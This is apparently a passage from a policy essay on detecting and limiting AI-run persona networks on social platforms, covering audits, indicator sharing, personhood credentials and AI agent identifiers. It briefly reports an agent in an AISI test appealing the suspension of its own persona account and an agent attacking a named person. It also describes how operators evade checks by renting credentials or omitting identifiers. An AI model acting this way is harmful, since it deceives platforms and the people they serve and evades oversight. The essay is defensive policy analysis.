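Keeping the tool inside the platform limits who can use it. The platform already has the posts and connection records, so it can run the tool without sharing them. Each search could require a stated reason and leave a log that the person searching can't alter. An outside auditor could inspect those logs, check the error rates and add test accounts to see whether the tool flags them. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, though not of each detection tool.

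An audit can't stop a lawful demand for data, and companies differ in how hard they resist such demands. The best protection is to store less. After each search, the platform could delete the scores of every account it didn't flag, since it can't disclose a link it no longer has. But it would have to repeat the comparisons later, and a court could order it to preserve some records. The platform could also report how many government demands sought linked accounts. According to EFF, only Reddit so far appears to publish separate figures for demands from the Department of Homeland Security.

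Human reviewers with access to connection records can catch some of the detector's mistakes. A first reviewer could decide whether the group is deceptive without seeing names or knowing which side the group supports. A second could then examine each account, because the detector may have grouped a real supporter with the personas. The Digital Services Act requires most platforms to explain suspensions, give users at least six months to complain, and involve people in deciding those complaints.

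During an appeal, a platform that suspects an account of being an AI-run persona will ask its owner to prove that she is a real person. A passport would prove this but would also reveal her identity, and if she refuses to provide one, she may look guilty. A written appeal proves little, since an agent in the AISI test appealed the suspension of one of its own accounts. The platform needs a way to check that the owner is a real person without learning who she is.

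Companies can also share indicators from networks they have removed, such as web domains, phone numbers and image fingerprints. This can expose an operation that uses several platforms. Domains that the operator registered reveal little about ordinary users, but IP and email addresses are riskier to share because real people may have used them too.

Hashing an indicator such as an IP address, which means scrambling it with a standard one-way function, doesn't keep it private. The older form of IP address, which is still common, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone who receives a hashed address can hash all of them and find the match. A better method, private set intersection, lets two companies learn which items appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. However, a dishonest participant can add guesses to its list and see which ones match.

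Shared indicators can also spread mistakes. If one platform wrongly lists Ana's email address, several others may suspend her, and she would have to appeal to each without knowing where the error began. Indicators should therefore expire, carry a stated level of confidence and never be enough on their own to suspend an account.

### Alternatives that need less linkage

A platform could instead limit how many accounts one person can open. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. It could work as follows:

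1. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks that Ana is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, *k*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When she joins a site called *s*, her phone calculates a code, *F*(*k*, *s*), where *F* is a function that nobody can practically reverse.
4. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing *k*.

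If Ana tried to join the same site again, her phone would produce the same code, and the site would reject it. On another site, she would have an unrelated code, so the two sites couldn't use the codes to link her accounts. Even the issuer couldn't tell which sites she had joined.

Ana could keep her pseudonymous account if the site accepted up to three codes per person, calculated as *F*(*k*, *s*, 1), *F*(*k*, *s*, 2) and *F*(*k*, *s*, 3). The site could enforce this limit without knowing which codes belonged to the same person. The consulting firm would need credentials from at least 67 people for its 200 personas. Unlike any linkage tool, the limit would restrict the firm without producing a list that exposes Ana.

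But the firm could rent the credentials. At $20 each, 67 would cost $1,340, which a political client could easily afford. A real person can also let an agent use her account. The credential proves only that a person was behind the account when it was opened, so requiring one wouldn't have exposed Dark Clark's research center, which employed real people.

Issuers could also exclude people. Someone without identity documents or a suitable phone might not get a credential, and a government could refuse one to its critics. If the credential were optional, users might distrust accounts without one. Many of the people who most need anonymity might prefer not to approach an issuer.

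Identifiers for AI agents burden the people who run agents rather than every user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that leads to information about it. An investigator could then find out whom to contact when the agent causes trouble. In practice, the agent would sign its requests with a secret key, and a website would check the signature against a public register. Scott Shambaugh could have used such an identifier to reach the owner of the agent that attacked him.

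An operator who wants its agents to pass as people would leave out the agent identifier, and an agent without one looks much like a person to a website. Identifiers are therefore most useful for dealing with accidents and for recognizing agents whose operators disclose them, which a platform could exclude from its search for hidden ones. A platform could keep out some hidden agents by requiring either a personhood credential or an agent identifier, but people could then no longer join without a credential.

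*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, combines detection with measures that need less information about users. Its 2025 preprint made the following proposals.

| Proposal | Does it need to link real accounts? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated swarms | Yes | Real groups coordinate too |
| Simulated attacks before elections | No | Simulated users may be unrealistic |
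| Audits of platforms | Only to check links the platform has made | Auditors depend on the platform's records |
| "AI shields" that warn users on their own devices | Not necessarily | People who are wrongly labeled may never know |
| Tests of how persuasive models are | No | Operators can choose an untested model |
| Watermarks and proof of where content came from | No | Rewriting can remove watermarks, and posts may be too short |
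| An international AI Influence Observatory | Only if it receives account data | Governments may disagree about what counts as manipulation |

Most of these measures would make a campaign more expensive or easier to study, but only the monitoring would directly find a hidden network, so the proposals reduce the need for linkage without replacing it. Simulated attacks are among the least intrusive proposals because a platform could use them to measure a detector's errors before running it on real users.

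The observatory could collect evidence from companies that each see only part of an operation. It wouldn't need account names for most of its work, because it could publish tactics, web domains and the number of personas in each network. Under the preprint's plan, the United Nations would support the observatory, but some UN members run influence operations themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa, which shares some authors with the Science article, proposes safeguards for training data, models, platforms, civic institutions and regional cooperation. Its account of Ethiopia shows why it matters who receives evidence of coordination. The state there has organized online influence to support its own narratives, so a list of suspected accounts could help it find people who dispute those narratives.
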